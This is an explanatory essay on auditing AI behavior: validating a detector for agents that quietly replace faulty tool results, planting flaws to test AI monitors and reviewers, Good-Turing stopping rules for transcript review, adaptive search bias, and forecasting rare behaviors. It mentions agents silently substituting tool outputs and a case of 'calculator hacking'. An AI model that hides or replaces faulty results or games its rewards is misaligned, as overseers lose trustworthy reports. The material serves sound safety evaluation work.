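*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a check of this kind on a program that detects when an agent quietly replaces a faulty result from one of its tools. Two people labeled a sample without seeing the program's answers. One marked ten cases that the program had not. In eight of these, the agent had repeated the same tool call, which the program's definition excludes. The second person agreed with the program on all eight. The check mainly exposed a question about the definition that reasonable people could answer differently,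 which is useful to a reviewer looking for unjudged behavior.

Random checks take a lot of time when failures are rare. Attenberg and colleagues consider a case in which one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech and a classifier misses 5 percent of those pages. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one that the classifier missed, which would take about 56 hours at ten seconds a page.

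*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends planting flaws and measuring how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. This takes much less reading and also tests whether the reviewers are paying attention. But it only covers flaws that somebody thought of, like the planted bugs on the game map.

### When to stop reading

After 120 transcripts, a reviewer may wonder whether it is worth continuing. The Good-Turing estimate uses the number of kinds of behavior they have seen exactly once:

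chance that the next transcript shows a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (transcripts read)

If six kinds have each appeared in just one of the 120 transcripts, the estimate is 6/120, or 5 percent. This works because, if you shuffle the 120 transcripts, the last one shows something the other 119 don't only when it is one of the six that contain a kind seen only once. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the estimate while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

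At 5 percent, about 44 of the archive's 880 unread transcripts probably show a kind of behavior the reviewer hasn't seen. Many of these may be harmless, so the chance of finding a new harmful kind is lower. The estimate depends on how finely the reviewer divides behavior into kinds. If they count every unusual apology as its own kind, the estimate may never fall to 5 percent.

With 120 transcripts, the guarantee behind the estimate is very loose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound that holds for any mix of kinds. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error after N independent samples is at most

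1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For N = 120 and γ = 0.05, this comes to 47 percentage points. The actual error is usually much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points this way would take more than 10,000 transcripts.

The simple formula also goes wrong when one transcript contains several new kinds. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example from software fuzzing. After 100 inputs, the program has run 1,021 pieces of code exactly once, mostly because one input opened a long new path. The formula then gives a probability of 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They recommend counting the inputs that reached such code instead. There were three, so the estimate is 3 percent. In tests on eight real programs, this version had about a fifth of the error. A reviewer can likewise count transcripts instead of kinds. If one transcript accounts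 for four of the six kinds seen once, only three transcripts contain such a kind, and the estimate is 2.5 percent.

### Why a search that learns is different

These estimates assume that every sample comes from the same source with fixed odds. Reading a finished archive in random order meets this assumption, but the estimates then apply only to that archive, not to real use or to what the search would find if it kept running.

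A search that learns from what it finds changes which behaviors it is likely to find next. Suppose a search tries 1,000 policies for a delivery robot, and none opens the kitchen door. All the common behaviors have appeared many times, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of seeing a new one is close to zero. Then one policy opens the door. The search saves it and makes altered copies, which soon produce dozens of kitchen behaviors. The earlier estimate couldn't have predicted them because the search had no practical way to reach them then.

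Greybox fuzzers breed from inputs that reach new code, much as novelty search breeds from unusual behaviors, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and finds that estimators designed for unguided testing substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who trusts those estimators could stop a run that would need to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

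They proposed estimators that allow for this bias, but it is hard to correct accurately. Lee and Böhme later compared three estimators on greybox fuzzing. One underestimated by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Their own method was the best of the three, but it typically overestimated by a factor of about 30. Overestimating is at least the safer error, although it could lead a tester to keep working long after there is nothing left worth finding.

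The remaining risk also depends on who is looking for flaws. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats it as the chance that an attacker finds a flaw the tester missed, assuming the attacker has no more resources and no better tools than the tester. The users of a popular AI system will together try far more inputs than any reviewer can, so a low estimate from ten hours of reading doesn't apply to them.

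The estimate also fluctuates as the reviewer reads, so someone who checks it repeatedly and stops the first time it drops below 5 percent has probably stopped when it was low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) introduces a bound on the chance of seeing something new, which stays valid no matter when the tester stops. The bound still requires independent samples from one source, so it suits a random sample of user conversations better than a running search.

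### Forecasting a behavior that rarely appears

Once a reviewer has found a worrying behavior, they may want to know how often users will encounter it. Jones and colleagues forecast this from a small set of test prompts. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one reply to it shows the behavior. They can measure chances far below one in a million because they can compute the model's probability of giving a particular reply without waiting for the model to produce it.

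The forecast relies on a pattern among the riskiest prompts. If p is the probability that the worst of n prompts elicits the behavior, then −log p tends to shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the behavior once in 10⁸ replies and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so it should shrink to 4.5 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and to about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000. That last prompt would produce the behavior about once in 2,400 replies.

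When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to tell a behavior that will probably never appear from one users will see every day. But each forecast depends on only the ten riskiest prompts in the test set, and it assumes that real prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts.

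Other methods make rare behavior more common in order to measure it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, then uses that version to estimate how often the normal one would produce harmful replies. This requires access to the model's weights, as well as a judge model to recognize the harm.

Both methods require someone to specify the behavior first. OpenAI could not have used either one to discover calculator hacking, but after a reviewer had found the first example, either might have helped estimate how common it would be.
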